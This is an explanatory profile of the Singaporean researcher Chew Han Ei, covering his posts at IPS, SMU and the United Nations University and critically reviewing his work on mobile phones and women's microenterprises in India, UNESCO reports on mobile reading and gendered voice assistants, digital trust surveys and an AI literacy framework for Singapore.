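# Chew Han Ei: career and research on digital trust, AI literacy and online harms

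## Who is Chew Han Ei, and what posts has he held?

Chew Han Ei is a Singaporean social scientist who studies how people adopt digital technology, why they trust it and how it harms them. His family name is Chew, which American and United Nations publications usually print last, as Han Ei Chew. He is Associate Director (Impact) at Singapore Management University (SMU). His profile at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a think tank within the National University of Singapore (NUS), also lists him as an adjunct senior research fellow. He is no longer on the full-time staff at IPS, but most of his writing on technology policy comes from his years there.

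Chew's job at SMU concerns universities more than phones or social media. The university's Office of Impact dates from July 2025 and exists to "advance, track, and communicate" what the university contributes to society, according to Singapore Management University's *Advancing societal impact*. Its work includes deciding how to measure those contributions, which fits his background in surveys and programme evaluation. *Dr Chew Han Ei*, a speaker profile from QS, the company behind the university rankings, gives his focus as how universities can demonstrate and strengthen the effects of their research on policy and society. He has also started to publish in this area. His Times Higher Education author page, *Chew Han Ei*, includes an article on student volunteering written with his SMU colleague Mark Chong. They argue that student service will remain an extracurricular activity unless universities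 put work into its design, preparation, partnerships and continuity.

Many pages still list Chew as head of the Governance and Economy cluster at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a post he held until early 2026. In the kit for its annual conference, IPS (2026) listed him as cluster head and senior research fellow, and as moderator of a panel on 26 January. He had moved to SMU by May, but neither institution's page on him gives a start date. In a photo caption from a 2026 lunch, SMU includes him in the "pioneer team" of its Office of Impact. Unless he held both posts at once, the office had been open for about half a year before he arrived.

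### What IPS is

IPS began in 1988 as an independent think tank to study public policy in Singapore and produce ideas for it. In 2008 it became an autonomous research centre of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, a graduate school of NUS. It surveys public attitudes, publishes its own numbered working papers, and brings officials together with academics and people from business and charities. IPS calls the January conference, Singapore Perspectives, its annual flagship. The speakers on Chew's panel there, on social capital in a digitally connected country, included a serving minister of state and Lim Sun Sun, a vice president of SMU who had written four newspaper commentaries with Chew since 2022.

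"Independent" needs some qualification, because IPS is much closer to the government than a reader used to American or British think tanks might assume, though that doesn't make its research wrong. Its director, Janadas Devan, was the government's Chief of Communications from 2012 to March 2023 and was still a Deputy Secretary in the Prime Minister's Office in January 2026. According to his biography in the conference kit, Chew collaborates closely with public agencies on their decisions and policies.

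On 1 April 2026 the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS) left the Lee Kuan Yew School and became a university-level research institute within NUS. IPS promised in its newsletter, *IPS Update Issue April 2026* (2026), that all programmes, publications and partnerships would continue and that staff would move across "with full continuity". IPS had already called itself autonomous inside the school, so the visible change is mostly in where it sits within the university. The move helps date Chew's biographies, because any that places IPS in the Lee Kuan Yew School was either written before April 2026 or has not been updated since.

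### Michigan State and the United Nations University

Chew earned a doctorate in Media and Information Studies from Michigan State University in 2012. His dissertation, *The Effects of Mobile Phones in Social and Economic Development* (Chew, 2012), was about 335 women running very small businesses in Chennai, India. Mark Levy, a communication scholar interested in technology and development, chaired the committee, which also included Robert LaRose, Hairong Li and Kurt DeMaagd. P. Vigneswara Ilavarasan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi let him use the data. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian government body, paid for the research.

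Besides his research on India, he worked at Michigan State with LaRose, DeMaagd and others on broadband adoption in American cities, the people who use computers in public libraries, and social networking among rural youth. A paper from that group on public broadband spending in the United States won a Top Paper Award at the International Communication Association's 2011 conference. His biographies give this American work little attention and tend to focus on the international projects. But it dealt with who adopts a technology and what stops others from adopting it, which is close to what he later studied in Singapore.

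His education before Michigan State is unclear, because the biographies from IPS, QS and Michigan State name no first degree and he does not mention one in his dissertation's acknowledgements. QS says he has designed and led social science research for more than two decades, so he would have started by about 2006. In 2013 he said his research on information and communication systems began in 2008. If both are right, he spent some years on other social research first, and none of these biographies covers them.

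After his doctorate, Chew became a research fellow at the United Nations University (UNU). The author note to *Mattering Matters* (2013), which he wrote with Ilavarasan and Levy, lists his employer as the university's World Institute for Development Economics Research (UNU-WIDER) in Helsinki. Addison (2013) wrote in the institute's newsletter, in *From the Editor's Desk (August 2013)*, that Chew had "recently joined the UNU-WIDER team". Chew's article in the same issue, *Telling the Truth about Information Communication Technology (ICT) and Development* (2013), criticised the technology-for-development field for overselling its results. In *From the Editor's Desk (May 2014)*, Addison (2014) still described him as a UNU-WIDER researcher.

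So he worked for the Helsinki institute from about mid-2013 to at least May 2014. It is unclear where he worked for roughly a year after his doctorate, but he may have spent some of that time at UNU's institute in Macau. UNU published an article by him, Ilavarasan and Levy in December 2012, months before he joined the Helsinki team. In January 2013 he presented a paper on crowdsourcing and poverty with Peter Haddawy, who directed the Macau institute. That August he had a poster at a medical informatics congress on a mobile system for the care of old people, a subject that fits the Macau institute, which specialised in software, better than a development economics institute. A period in Macau before Helsinki would explain all three, but this is a guess, since people also write papers with colleagues at other institutes.

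He began working for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, in the same years and has continued through all his later jobs. He co-wrote its reports on mobile reading (2014) and gender gaps in digital skills (2019), and he still advises it as an unpaid research consultant.

### The years before IPS

There is little evidence of where Chew worked between Helsinki and IPS. *Good intentions to read on mobiles are not good enough* (Chew and West, 2016) is a conference paper from May 2015 that drew on the UNESCO reading survey. A library record links it to the Wee Kim Wee School of Communication and Information at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. His co-author, Mark West, worked with him on the UNESCO reports, so the Singapore affiliation is more likely to be Chew's. If so, he was back in Singapore by about 2015 or 2016, though it is unclear what post he held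 or for how long.

His publication list is nearly empty for this period, with only one presentation between a conference paper in March 2016 and the UNESCO report of 2019. His newspaper and magazine commentaries stop in August 2013 and resume in June 2020. Such a gap often means a job that didn't centre on publishing, such as government or consulting work, but no biography names an employer.

A paper Chew presented with two co-authors in March 2018 helps show how he came to technology policy in Singapore. They gave "Measuring Digital Well-being for the Smart Nation" at UNESCO's Mobile Learning Week in Paris. Smart Nation is the Singapore government's programme for bringing digital technology into public services and daily life. His earlier published work had covered India, Indonesia, the United States and developing countries in general. The paper applied the same kind of measurement to a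 rich city-state where nearly everyone already had a phone, so counting phone owners would reveal very little.

He returned to that subject in June 2020, in a commentary with Natalie Pang for the Singapore news outlet TODAY, under a headline that warned against defining the digital access problem as a divide. The following year he and Carol Soon, who became his most frequent co-author, wrote IPS Working Paper No. 39, which proposed a single framework for digital literacy in Singapore. In December 2021 they published a review of digital inclusion in the country. He turned to his two best-known subjects in March 2022, when *The Straits Times*, Singapore's main English-language newspaper, ran a piece he had written with Soon on rebuilding digital trust and, five days later, one with Lim on online harm to women. He was publishing more often by 2025, when he wrote ten commentaries, eight of them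 about the internet, social media or AI.

### At IPS

His biographies do not give the year he joined IPS. The 2021 working paper is the earliest item on his list that carries the institute's name, so 2021 is the latest plausible date. The June 2020 commentary may mean he was there a year earlier, but the list also includes plenty of work from before he joined, so the commentary's inclusion is weak evidence.

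His first known position was in the IPS Social Lab, the institute's centre for research on social indicators. *About She*, the leadership page of the women's charity SG Her Empowerment, lists him as a senior research fellow there. The page is undated but refers to a government White Paper of 2022, so it dates from that year or later. He later moved to lead the Governance and Economy cluster, and was in that post by 2025. An older, undated edition of the Institute of Policy Studies' *Staff Directory* lists Christopher Gee as both head of that cluster and deputy director of IPS. Gee was still deputy director in 2026, so he seems to have given up only the cluster.

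That year he returned to Michigan State as a visiting fellow at the Quello Center, which studies media and information policy. He gave two lectures, on how to measure digital trust and on Singapore's approach to online harms. The centre's announcement of the first, *Measuring Digital Trust*, described him as the current head of Governance and Economy, the oldest research unit at IPS, so he held the fellowship alongside his Singapore job.

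Some web pages for work from 2023 onwards already describe Chew as an adjunct, which would be strange for someone who went on to run a cluster. He could have been an adjunct, rejoined the full-time staff and become an adjunct again in 2026. More likely, the pages show the title he took in 2026, because websites often print an author's current title beside old articles. This can't be confirmed without a dated copy of one of those pages.

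Besides technology, Chew's main subjects at IPS were youth and citizen engagement. He has studied how young Singaporeans become adults with Vincent Chua, an NUS sociologist. Their 2021 chapter for the National Youth Council examined how the steps into adulthood affect life satisfaction, and a 2025 article in the *Journal of Sociology*, with two further co-authors, examined how COVID-19 widened gaps in well-being among youth between 2017 and 2022. The two also wrote a newspaper defence of the "strawberry" generation, a nickname for young people who supposedly bruise easily. For IPS Working Paper No. 73, Eddie Choo, Chew and Gee surveyed 2,000 residents to find out why only some take part in civic life. According to an IPS summary from April 2026, outlook mattered more than demographics, and respondents fell into five profiles based on their beliefs about collective action and about working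 with people unlike themselves. The three recommended that organisers choose different formats for different outlooks, look beyond government-led consultations, and treat sceptics as selective about what they join. The advice is sensible, but a survey like this has trouble telling cause from effect. People who believe in collective action may take part more because of that belief, or they may have come to believe in it after joining something that worked.

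### Boards, committees and a newsletter

Chew sits on the board of the charity SG Her Empowerment, whose leadership page is undated. The lawyer Stefanie Yuen Thio founded it after a national working group on online harms found that many victims did not know where to get help. Its first big project was a support centre for people targeted online, mainly women and girls. Chew's research covers the same problem, and he has argued in print for stronger action on it. The board seat gives him a view of actual cases that most survey researchers lack, but it also means he is not a detached observer.

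He sits on the steering committee of the Digital for Life Fund, which supports digital inclusion projects in Singapore. SG Her Empowerment also lists him as an outside scientist on the research ethics boards of Nanyang Technological University and the National Healthcare Group, a public hospital group, and as an expert with UNESCO's Inclusive Policy Lab. His more recent biographies don't mention the ethics boards, so he may have stepped down from them.

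He also writes a Substack newsletter, *The Chart Doctor Has Issues*, in which he explains how to present data well and sometimes criticises bad charts.

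## What did his early research find about phones, women and development?

By 2011 the world had more than six billion mobile phone subscriptions, roughly three-quarters of them in developing countries. Yet there was little sign that the tiny businesses many poor people live on had become more productive. In his dissertation, Chew asked why, echoing the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He concluded that most owners rarely used their phones for work, and that those who did gained mainly if they already wanted to grow their businesses. The evidence on how owners used their phones is much stronger than the evidence on who gained.

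The optimism he was questioning had some basis. Researchers in information and communication technology for development (ICT4D), the study of whether phones, computers and the internet help poorer people, had found some striking results. In one study that Chew reviewed, Robert Jensen found that fishermen in Kerala, India, used phones to compare prices before choosing where to sell their catch. Price differences between markets shrank, and both sellers and buyers were better off. But these gains were for a whole market, and studies of individual businesses were fewer and less encouraging. In Rwanda, Jonathan Donner found that only a third of small-business owners' calls were about business.

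### The Mumbai studies

Chew began with data that his supervisor Mark Levy and P. Vigneswara Ilavarasan had collected in Mumbai. In *ICTs and Urban Microenterprises*, Ilavarasan and Levy (2010) describe interviews in 2009 with 329 men and 231 women who ran businesses with one to nineteen hired workers. They thank Chew, then a doctoral student, for crunching the numbers. Their interviewers walked randomly chosen streets, but the first 330 interviews included only one woman, so for the women's survey they asked each owner to lead them to others. Ilavarasan and Levy describe both samples as "probability-based", but the 231 women are not a random sample of Mumbai's businesswomen, because women who know one another tend to be alike.

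Over the previous year, 12% of the women's businesses had grown and 36% had shrunk. Women with access to more kinds of technology reported somewhat better growth, but access and the other factors analyzed together explained only 9% of the variation between businesses. A similar analysis of the men produced no significant results.

In *The Economic Impact of Information and Communication Technologies (ICTs) on Microenterprises*, Chew, Ilavarasan and Levy (2010) reported that the growth of the women's businesses was also related to their motivation to use technology for business. But motivation was not significant in Ilavarasan and Levy's regression once they accounted for access and other factors. The Mumbai research therefore offered only weak evidence for the role of motivation, which became central in the Chennai research.

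Chew, Levy and Ilavarasan (2011), in *Limited impact of ICTs on microenterprise growth*, analysed the same 231 women with a structural equation model. Researchers using this method draw a diagram of which factors influence which, then use software to estimate all the links together and check how well the whole diagram fits the data. They found a statistically significant but small link from ICT access to business growth. A good fit means the diagram could be right, but other diagrams might fit equally well, such as one in which growing businesses buy more technology.

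### The Chennai dissertation

For the dissertation, interviewers surveyed 598 women in Chennai between March and May 2011. They found 298 through random walks and 150 through lists of women with microloans. The other 150 worked in leather, plastics or engineering, and interviewers reached them through local contacts. More than half of all the women had no hired workers outside their immediate family. Chew's main analysis covers the 335 women who owned a mobile phone.

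Owning a phone made no visible difference to growth, even though the phone owners were better educated and had more hired workers. Women with phones reported average growth of 6.26% and women without them 6.62%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The most likely reason is how the women used their phones. Chew asked them how often they spoke by phone with their customers, employees and suppliers, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average was 1.64, compared with 3.53 for calls with family and friends. This may be the most useful finding in the dissertation, because a phone can do little to raise a firm's output if its owner seldom uses it for work. Most of these women had little reason to use their phones for work, since nearly nine in ten of the businesses drew their customers from the neighbourhood.

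Chew used a weaker measure for growth, which was each woman's own estimate of the percentage change in her revenue over a year. Few owners of such businesses keep accounts, and earlier interviews had shown that they would not disclose their income in rupees, presumably for fear of tax. Chew acknowledged that these percentages don't show whether the extra money was enough to lift a family out of poverty.

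### Did motivated owners gain more?

A regression estimates how growth varies with one factor while holding others constant. In Chew's basic regression, business use of the phone had almost no link with growth. He then added an interaction term, which multiplies two factors together so that the effect of one can depend on the level of the other. In simplified form:

growth = a + b × use + c × motivation + d × (use × motivation) + other factors

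The gain from an extra unit of use is then b + d × motivation. If d is positive, the same increase in business calls goes with more growth for a more motivated owner than for a less motivated one. Chew's estimate of d was positive and statistically significant (p = 0.02). He then used the model to predict growth for different kinds of owner. "Low" and "high" in the table mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

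| Motivation to grow | Growth at low business use | Growth at high business use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.11% | 3.27% | 0.16 points |
| Average | 4.34% | 7.80% | 3.46 points |
| High | 5.56% | 12.34% | 6.78 points |

An owner with little wish to expand gains almost nothing by going from low to high business use of her phone, while an ambitious owner who does the same more than doubles her growth rate. Chew concluded that a phone makes a substantial difference to a business only when its owner both wants to expand it and uses the phone for work.

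The table makes the result look stronger than it is. Adding the interaction explained only about 2% more of the variation in growth, and the full model explained about 9%. "High" use was only about 2.4 on the five-point scale. The table's predictions also don't quite match the regression. The table shows an owner of average motivation gaining 3.46 points from extra use, while the regression shows almost no gain. The predictions probably come from a simpler model that left out some of the other factors. A rough calculation with all of them included shows the same pattern, but with a smaller gain of about 4 points for the ambitious owner and a small loss for the unmotivated one.

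Another problem is that the score he called growth orientation, which stands for motivation here, may reflect good business prospects as well as drive. Its six statements include expecting to earn more within a year and having "substantial demand" for one's products. A woman whose business is already doing well has good reason to agree with both, however ambitious she is.

### What owners believed about their phones

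Chew also asked the women what their phones had done for them, using statements such as "after I bought my mobile phone, my profits increased". When he used these answers as the measure of success, his regression explained 69% of the variation, compared with at most 11% when he used reported changes in revenue. He took the gap as a sign that owners may overestimate how much their phones help, perhaps because they want to please the interviewer or believe the marketing.

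That is plausible, but the 69% doesn't measure how much the phones helped. The best predictor by far was another set of opinions about the phone, such as whether it helped the owner get more work done, and people who like their phones will tend to agree with both sets of statements. The correlation between believed benefits and reported growth is more informative, and it was only 0.24. He advised researchers not to rely on asking people whether a technology has helped them, and that advice holds up well.

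### Mattering

Chew thought economists were overlooking some of the effects of phones, since these women mostly used them to talk to family and friends. To measure a social benefit, he borrowed "mattering" from social psychology, where it means a person's sense of how significant she is to others. Its three parts are her sense that others notice her, care about her and rely on her. He preferred it to "empowerment", which he considered vague and politicised.

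He adapted the idea to business owners with 14 statements, such as one that a woman's husband showed her more respect because of her business. Reliance was hard to measure, so he used the woman's financial independence as a stand-in. Women who made and took more social calls scored higher on mattering, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in social calls went with a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation in mattering. Motivation to grow had a link twice as strong, at 0.43. Mattering had no correlation with business growth, so the women who felt they mattered were not simply those whose businesses were growing.

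In *Mattering Matters* (2015, first published online in 2013), Chew, Ilavarasan and Levy concluded that phone use plays "a significant role" in women's sense that they matter. It is uncertain whether phone use causes this feeling, since a woman with a warm and supportive family probably calls home more and feels more valued even if the phone has no effect.

Chew acknowledged that a stronger sense of mattering might lead women to use their phones more, and that a survey taken at a single time could not definitively show what caused what. He proposed following owners for several years or running field experiments. Yet he also argued that statistical modelling supported his claims about effects, which overstates the evidence because the regressions assume which way the effect runs and do not test it.

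### Amplification

Chew concluded more broadly from these results that technology amplifies the intentions and abilities people already have but does not create them. Much of this amplification thesis came from Kentaro Toyama, a co-founder of Microsoft Research India, whom Chew cites for the view that technology is only about 10% of the solution. Toyama held that technology projects work best when they strengthen efforts that are already succeeding.

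The Chennai data fit the thesis's account of intentions but fit its account of abilities badly. If phones enlarge existing abilities, educated owners should have gained the most from using them for business. Chew tested for this "rich get richer" pattern and found the reverse. Among the less educated, predicted growth rose from 1.57% at low business use to 8.83% at high use, while among the more educated it rose by less than one percentage point. He welcomed this as a sign that phones could narrow the gap, and even suggested that the long-standing emphasis on girls' schooling might need revision. One statistical interaction in one survey is far too little evidence for that.

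In August 2013, Chew applied the thesis to his own field in an essay for his institute at the United Nations University. He complained that advocates of technology for development admitted its limits among themselves but stressed its benefits in public. He thought they were in a difficult position, because funders want simple solutions and may reject a proposal that is honest about likely failures. He countered their optimism by citing governments that hired bloggers to discredit opponents, toxic electronic waste in poor countries, and biometric identity schemes in places without privacy laws. He wanted projects to combine technology with measures such as teacher training and stronger institutions. He also wanted research on how people use technology to do harm, including online scams, years before he became known for writing about online harms.

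Amplification explains some of these examples better than others. It fits a government that uses the internet to silence critics, but not electronic waste, which poisons people who may never have used the devices and doesn't enlarge anyone's intentions. Chew's essay is about telling the whole truth, but its footnote citing his own research on Indian businesses as support for amplification doesn't mention how small the effect was.

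### Later research

Later work mostly supports his claim that access is not enough. GSMA's *Understanding women micro-entrepreneurs' use of mobile phones for business* (2023) covers ten low- and middle-income countries. Phone payments were common where mobile money was well established, as in Kenya and Ghana, but many other business uses were much rarer. GSMA, which represents mobile operators and so has an interest in wider phone use, also found that in seven of the ten countries, more than a quarter of female micro-entrepreneurs had no handset. Lack of access was therefore still a barrier for many women, as Chew had conceded it was in remote areas.

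Trickle Up's *Understanding Digital Agency* (2026) comes closest to the idea of amplification. This qualitative study of women in India, which the anti-poverty charity produced with the research firm Quicksand, concludes that the same help works differently depending on where a woman starts. But it emphasizes her circumstances as well as her drive, including whether she has steady use of a phone, which is how she builds skill. This is a useful correction, because a woman who shares her husband's phone may look unmotivated in a survey when she can't get hold of it.

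Research on marginalised women in China suggests that social calls may not always be good for women. According to *Beyond the gender (dis)empowerment dichotomy* (2021), phones made it easier for more powerful family members to watch these women and interfere in their lives, but also gave the women new ways to avoid or manage those relatives. Chew asked how often women talked to family and friends, but not whether they welcomed the calls.

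None of this work repeats his test of whether motivated owners gain more from a phone, so that finding still rests largely on Chennai.

### The UNESCO reports

Chew's two reports for UNESCO reached many more people than his academic papers. He co-wrote both, and it is unclear which parts are his.

He and Mark West wrote *Reading in the Mobile Era* (2014) from a survey of more than 4,000 people in seven developing countries, including India, Nigeria and Ethiopia. The respondents used Worldreader Mobile, a service that offers free books on basic phones. About 62% said they read more now that they could read on a phone, and about a third read to children from their phones. Most of the readers were men, but women read for 207 minutes a month, compared with 33 for men.

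The people surveyed had already chosen to read on their phones, so we can learn little from the survey about how a phone would affect someone with no interest in books. The 62% figure also comes from asking people to judge what a technology did for them, a kind of question Chew had warned about two years earlier. The minutes spent reading are better evidence of a difference between women and men, but only among people who used the service.

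*I'd Blush If I Could* (2019), by West, Rebecca Kraut and Chew, is mainly about why women have weaker digital skills than men and how education could close the gap. It became famous for its section on voice assistants. The title is a reply that Siri, Apple's assistant, once gave to a user who called it a sexist name. The three argued that companies gave assistants female voices by default and had them give meek or flirtatious answers to abuse, which could teach people to see women as obliging helpers who put up with mistreatment. They recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage insults.

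The report had good evidence that assistants behaved this way, because anyone could check the replies. It had much less evidence that talking to Siri changed how people treated women. News outlets in many countries covered the report, focusing far more on its criticism of the assistants than on its proposals on education.

Apple had already replaced the "blush" answer with a flat one by the time the report came out. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and asked new users to choose, and Amazon added a male-sounding voice to Alexa. It's hard to know how much UNESCO influenced either change, since other critics had made the same complaint for years. Newer assistants compose their answers as they go, so a fixed list of coy replies is no longer the main worry, but the argument about voices has continued. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after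 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her.

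## What does he say builds digital trust and AI literacy?

Chew says people trust digital systems when they believe the systems are secure, fair, transparent and reliable, expect a remedy if something goes wrong, and have the skills to judge what they are using. His work on AI literacy is about those skills. In 2026 he connected digital trust and AI literacy, warning that AI could leave less trusting people behind. He has decent evidence that these beliefs and skills correlate with trust, but much less that they cause it.

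### From a bank scam to a model of trust

His first article on digital trust followed a phishing scam in which criminals took at least S$8.5 million from at least 469 customers of OCBC, a Singapore bank. In *Rebuilding digital trust*, Chew and Soon (2022) pointed to reports that some older people had cancelled their internet banking accounts after the scam.

The next year, Chew, Tan and Soon (2023) published a longer study, *Digital Trust and Why It Matters*, for which they reviewed about 223 sources and interviewed four academics. They found that companies and consultants had written more about digital trust than scholars had, and that the term had no agreed definition. They distinguished "mechanical" trust, or confidence that a technology will work reliably and predictably, from "relational" trust, which is closer to the trust between people and varies with a user's skills, experience and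 social ties.

Later in 2023, Chew turned the review into a model that researchers could test, in *To stop the erosion of digital trust, measure it*. He argued that people must be able to measure trust before they can rebuild it. His model starts with features of the system, such as security, which the organisation running it can control. It adds traits of the user, such as digital literacy, over which the organisation has less control. Both affect outcomes, including how people feel about a service (confidence, satisfaction) and what they do (sign up, keep using it, recommend it).

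Chew based much of his account of digital trust on the World Economic Forum's work. He used its definition of digital trust, which is people's expectation that technologies and the organisations providing them will protect everyone's interests and uphold society's values. He also used its outcome measures and its eight features of trustworthy technology, which are cybersecurity, safety, transparency, interoperability, auditability, redressability (whether a wronged user can get a remedy), fairness and privacy. His main addition, drawn from academic research, was to include the user as a factor in trust.

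He also changed what the features measure. The World Economic Forum wrote its 2023 white paper on measuring trust for leaders making decisions about technology, and some of its measures are facts about an organisation, such as how quickly it aims to restore a system after an attack. Chew's later survey measured what the public believed, which can differ from the facts. For example, a bank's customers may doubt its security even when it is excellent, or never have had reason to think about it when it is poor.

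### The survey test

Chew called his model a work in progress that needed more evidence. According to the Quello Center, he piloted a questionnaire in Singapore. He and Carol Soon, Kam Tai Tong, Harkiran Kaur and Chin Shuen Lin reported the full test in *Measuring Digital Trust* (IPS Working Paper No. 72, February 2026). The outcome they studied was "institutional trust", the public's trust in institutions' ability to govern and manage digital systems.

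In *AI's Real Inequality Risk*, an April 2026 article, Chew reported that five features of the system were associated with higher institutional trust: cybersecurity, fairness, transparency, reliability and redressability. Together they accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust between respondents, which is a strong result for a survey of attitudes. Digital literacy was the strongest predictor among personal traits, and it was still associated with higher trust after the researchers accounted for what people thought of the systems.

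Neither this article nor the summaries from IPS give the sample size, the survey dates, the questions or the separate effect of each factor, and Chew describes the method only as "statistical modelling". The separate effects matter most for policy, because a ministry with a limited budget would want to know whether better complaints handling increases trust more than better security does, and a combined figure doesn't show that.

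Four of the five features were on the World Economic Forum's list, and the fifth, reliability, came from the 2023 review. Privacy is surprisingly missing, given that the review noted that Singapore scored especially low on privacy concerns in a Tufts University scorecard. Cybersecurity may now cover part of it, since Chew now defines cybersecurity as including protection against the misuse of data.

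In its newsletter, the Institute of Policy Studies (2026) said the survey was nationally representative and called the six factors "key drivers" of trust. The paper's summary page instead refers to what is "most strongly associated" with trust, and the evidence supports only that weaker claim. From one representative survey, researchers can estimate how much residents trust institutions with digital systems and which beliefs tend to accompany that trust, but they can't establish which came first. Someone who already trusts the government may assume that its systems are secure and fair without knowing anything about them, and would give the same answers as someone who came to trust it by using good systems.

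Chew and colleagues had described this problem themselves in 2023. Trust is both a cause and an effect of using online government services, because people need some trust in a government before they will use its services, and good experiences then add to that trust.

Part of the link in the trust survey may also come from a general attitude that affects all of a person's answers, as probably happened when the women in Chennai rated their phones. The literacy measure has a similar weakness because it relies on how confident people said they were with digital platforms, data and online content. People who overrate their skills may also overrate the systems.

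Even so, Chew concluded that trust is "responsive to governance architecture and institutional design choices". That may be true, but to show it he would need evidence that trust changes, such as surveys of the same people before and after an agency opened a better complaints channel. A cheaper test would be to describe an imaginary service to respondents, mention a right of appeal to only a random half, and compare how much each half trusted the service.

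Integrity is a plausible factor missing from the six that IPS lists, although Chew mentioned it in 2023. The Asian Development Bank's *Enabling Safe and Inclusive Use of AI in Southeast Asia* cites research on digital financial services by the Tech for Good Institute, the non-profit that published both of Chew's solo articles on trust. The research found that whether people thought a provider had integrity was one of the most consistent predictors of trust across Southeast Asia. Integrity seems different from the other factors because a company can be secure and reliable and still strike its customers as greedy.

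### From digital literacy to AI literacy

Digital literacy is the only one of the six factors that belongs to the user, so it is the one schools and libraries can teach. In their 2021 digital literacy framework (IPS Working Paper No. 39), Chew and Soon wanted agencies to coordinate their teaching around benchmarks and a baseline of skills for work, which people could deepen over time. They also discussed how digital divides shift once nearly everyone has access, when differences in what people can do with it matter more.

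IPS Working Paper No. 58 (2024), with Soon as first author, dealt with own-account workers, self-employed people without staff. It stressed abilities that don't depend on a specific device or program, such as critical thinking, adaptability and learning how to learn, which makes sense for people with no employer to train them.

Chew then turned to AI in *Four everyday AI competencies to make Singapore’s Smart Nation 2.0 work* (2024). Smart Nation 2.0 is the government's 2024 revision of its digital programme, and it emphasises trust and inclusion more than the original did.

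Chew made his most detailed proposal in February 2026, in *Unified AI Literacy Framework for Singapore* (Chew, Soon and Kaur, 2026). They cite a survey in which 73% of people in Singapore said they used AI regularly, the highest share among advanced economies, but point out that high use doesn't mean equal skill. Use also varies with education: 84% of degree holders in Singapore use AI chatbots, compared with 31% of people with secondary education or below, according to a commentary by Laurel Teo that the Institute of Policy Studies summarised.

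The three call such differences an "AI divide", which covers access to AI, the ability to use it and the results people get from it. They add that AI can harm people who never use it, through scams and fake videos. Some of their evidence for this is weak. They write that American losses from "AI-enabled elder fraud" rose from $840 million in 2019 to $4.9 billion in 2024, but those are roughly the FBI's totals for all reported internet crime against people over 60, whether or not the criminals used AI.

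### Gaps in Singapore's programmes

Chew and colleagues compared the AI content of four national programmes in Singapore with DigComp 3.0, the European Commission's framework of digital skills, to find gaps in the country's teaching. All four teach people to find and evaluate information and to stay safe, but only the Education Ministry's plan for schools also covers communication, content creation and problem-solving. The other three come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Cyber Security Agency and the National Library Board. On AI, the Cyber Security Agency's material covers only deepfakes, and the library's covers only deepfakes and generative AI.

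This suggests the gap is mainly among adults. Pupils should cover all five areas at school, while retired people in public classes will mostly learn to look things up with a chatbot and recognise fakes.

But the comparison marks syllabuses with ticks and crosses, and does not measure what learners could do afterwards. It omits courses from AI Singapore, a national AI programme, because there was too little public information about the skills they cover. It also omits SkillsFuture for the Digital Workplace, which the paper discusses separately, although that programme gives working adults hands-on practice with AI tools. Including it would probably make the adult gap look smaller.

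### What the framework requires

Their framework has nine components, numbered from 0 to 8. Components 0 to 6 revise the 2021 framework, and the other two are new. Suppose that a self-employed woman in Singapore bakes cakes at home for sale and has started using a chatbot to help with the business. The framework might apply to her like this:

| Component | What people should be able to do | What the baker might do |
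|---|---|---|
| 0. Foundations | Operate devices and basic software, write a prompt, understand simple AI output | Ask the chatbot on her phone to describe a cake for her menu |
| 1. Information | Search for information, judge it and draw out the main ideas | Ask about the rules for home food businesses, then check the answer on the regulator's website |
| 2. Safety | Protect devices, personal data and other people | Keep customers' names and addresses out of her prompts |
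| 3. Communication and collaboration | Work with others through AI while aware of its limits | Translate a message for a customer and confirm the order in simple words |
| 4. Content creation and computational thinking | Make and refine content, respect copyright, give a computer instructions | Design a poster without copying a cartoon character |
| 5. Problem-solving | Identify a need and adapt a tool to meet it | Build a simple order tracker after missing two deliveries |
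| 6. Career-related competences | Use specialised tools and assess AI output in one's own field | Notice that a recipe scaled up by the chatbot has too much baking powder |
| 7. Contextual competences | Think critically, adapt, keep learning | Decide that she will not rely on AI for allergen lists |
| 8. Ethics | Recognise bias and error, act fairly and openly | Avoid passing off an AI-generated picture as a photo of her cake |

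Most of this would be useful to her, and checking allergens could prevent a serious accident, but it is a lot to ask of one person. Some of it also overlaps. Problem-solving is both its own component and an item under contextual competences, and ethical awareness appears under both contextual competences and ethics. Chew and colleagues want clear expectations for how learners progress, but they set no proficiency levels for the nine components and offer no test, so she wouldn't know how good she has to be.

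They also matched the framework to three existing courses, from Certiport, the ICDL Foundation and Microsoft. Their table has no example from any course for four of the nine components: communication, problem-solving, career-related competences and contextual competences. So the framework gives the least guidance on how to teach judgement and adaptability, which its creators consider at least as important as job-specific skills.

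They recommend that Singapore have a common framework that goes beyond awareness and safety to practical use, and that covers AI in general, not only generative AI. They also recommend that it include career-related and contextual skills, with clear benchmarks. They intend it as a reference point for agencies and course providers, not a fixed curriculum. They add that it can't replace regulation and that institutions and platforms share responsibility for safe AI. This qualification matters because a long list of personal skills makes it easy to blame people for falling for scams.

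### The "trust divide"

In *AI's Real Inequality Risk*, Chew argues that the benefits of AI in Southeast Asia depend on "trust capacity", meaning credible safeguards combined with users who know enough to judge them. He expects people with both the safeguards and the knowledge to adopt AI and gain from it, and those without them to withdraw or come to harm. In his view, if trust capacity stays concentrated among digitally skilled people and firms, AI will reproduce existing inequalities.

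His evidence is thin for a claim about a whole region. The survey covers only Singapore, which is far richer than most of its neighbours, and the article has no figures on trust from any other Southeast Asian country. It also has no figures showing that people with more trust adopt more AI or earn more as a result.

His earlier work gives some reason to doubt the link between trust and adoption. The 2023 review described digital technology spreading while trust in it fell. The AI literacy paper cites Singapore's very high use of AI and a survey that found the country's workers highly sceptical of it. People often use tools they distrust because an employer or a bank gives them little choice.

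Other research supports parts of the argument. RSIS's *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), from a school of international studies in Singapore, also warns of a coming AI divide between demographic groups. Its researchers thought fear of AI probably came from uncertainty and a lack of knowledge, which fits Chew's emphasis on literacy. CIIP's *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (2025), from a policy group at Cambridge University, warns that AI could undermine trust and reinforce inequality if governance fails to keep up. On that view, low trust may be more a result of poor governance than a cause of inequality.

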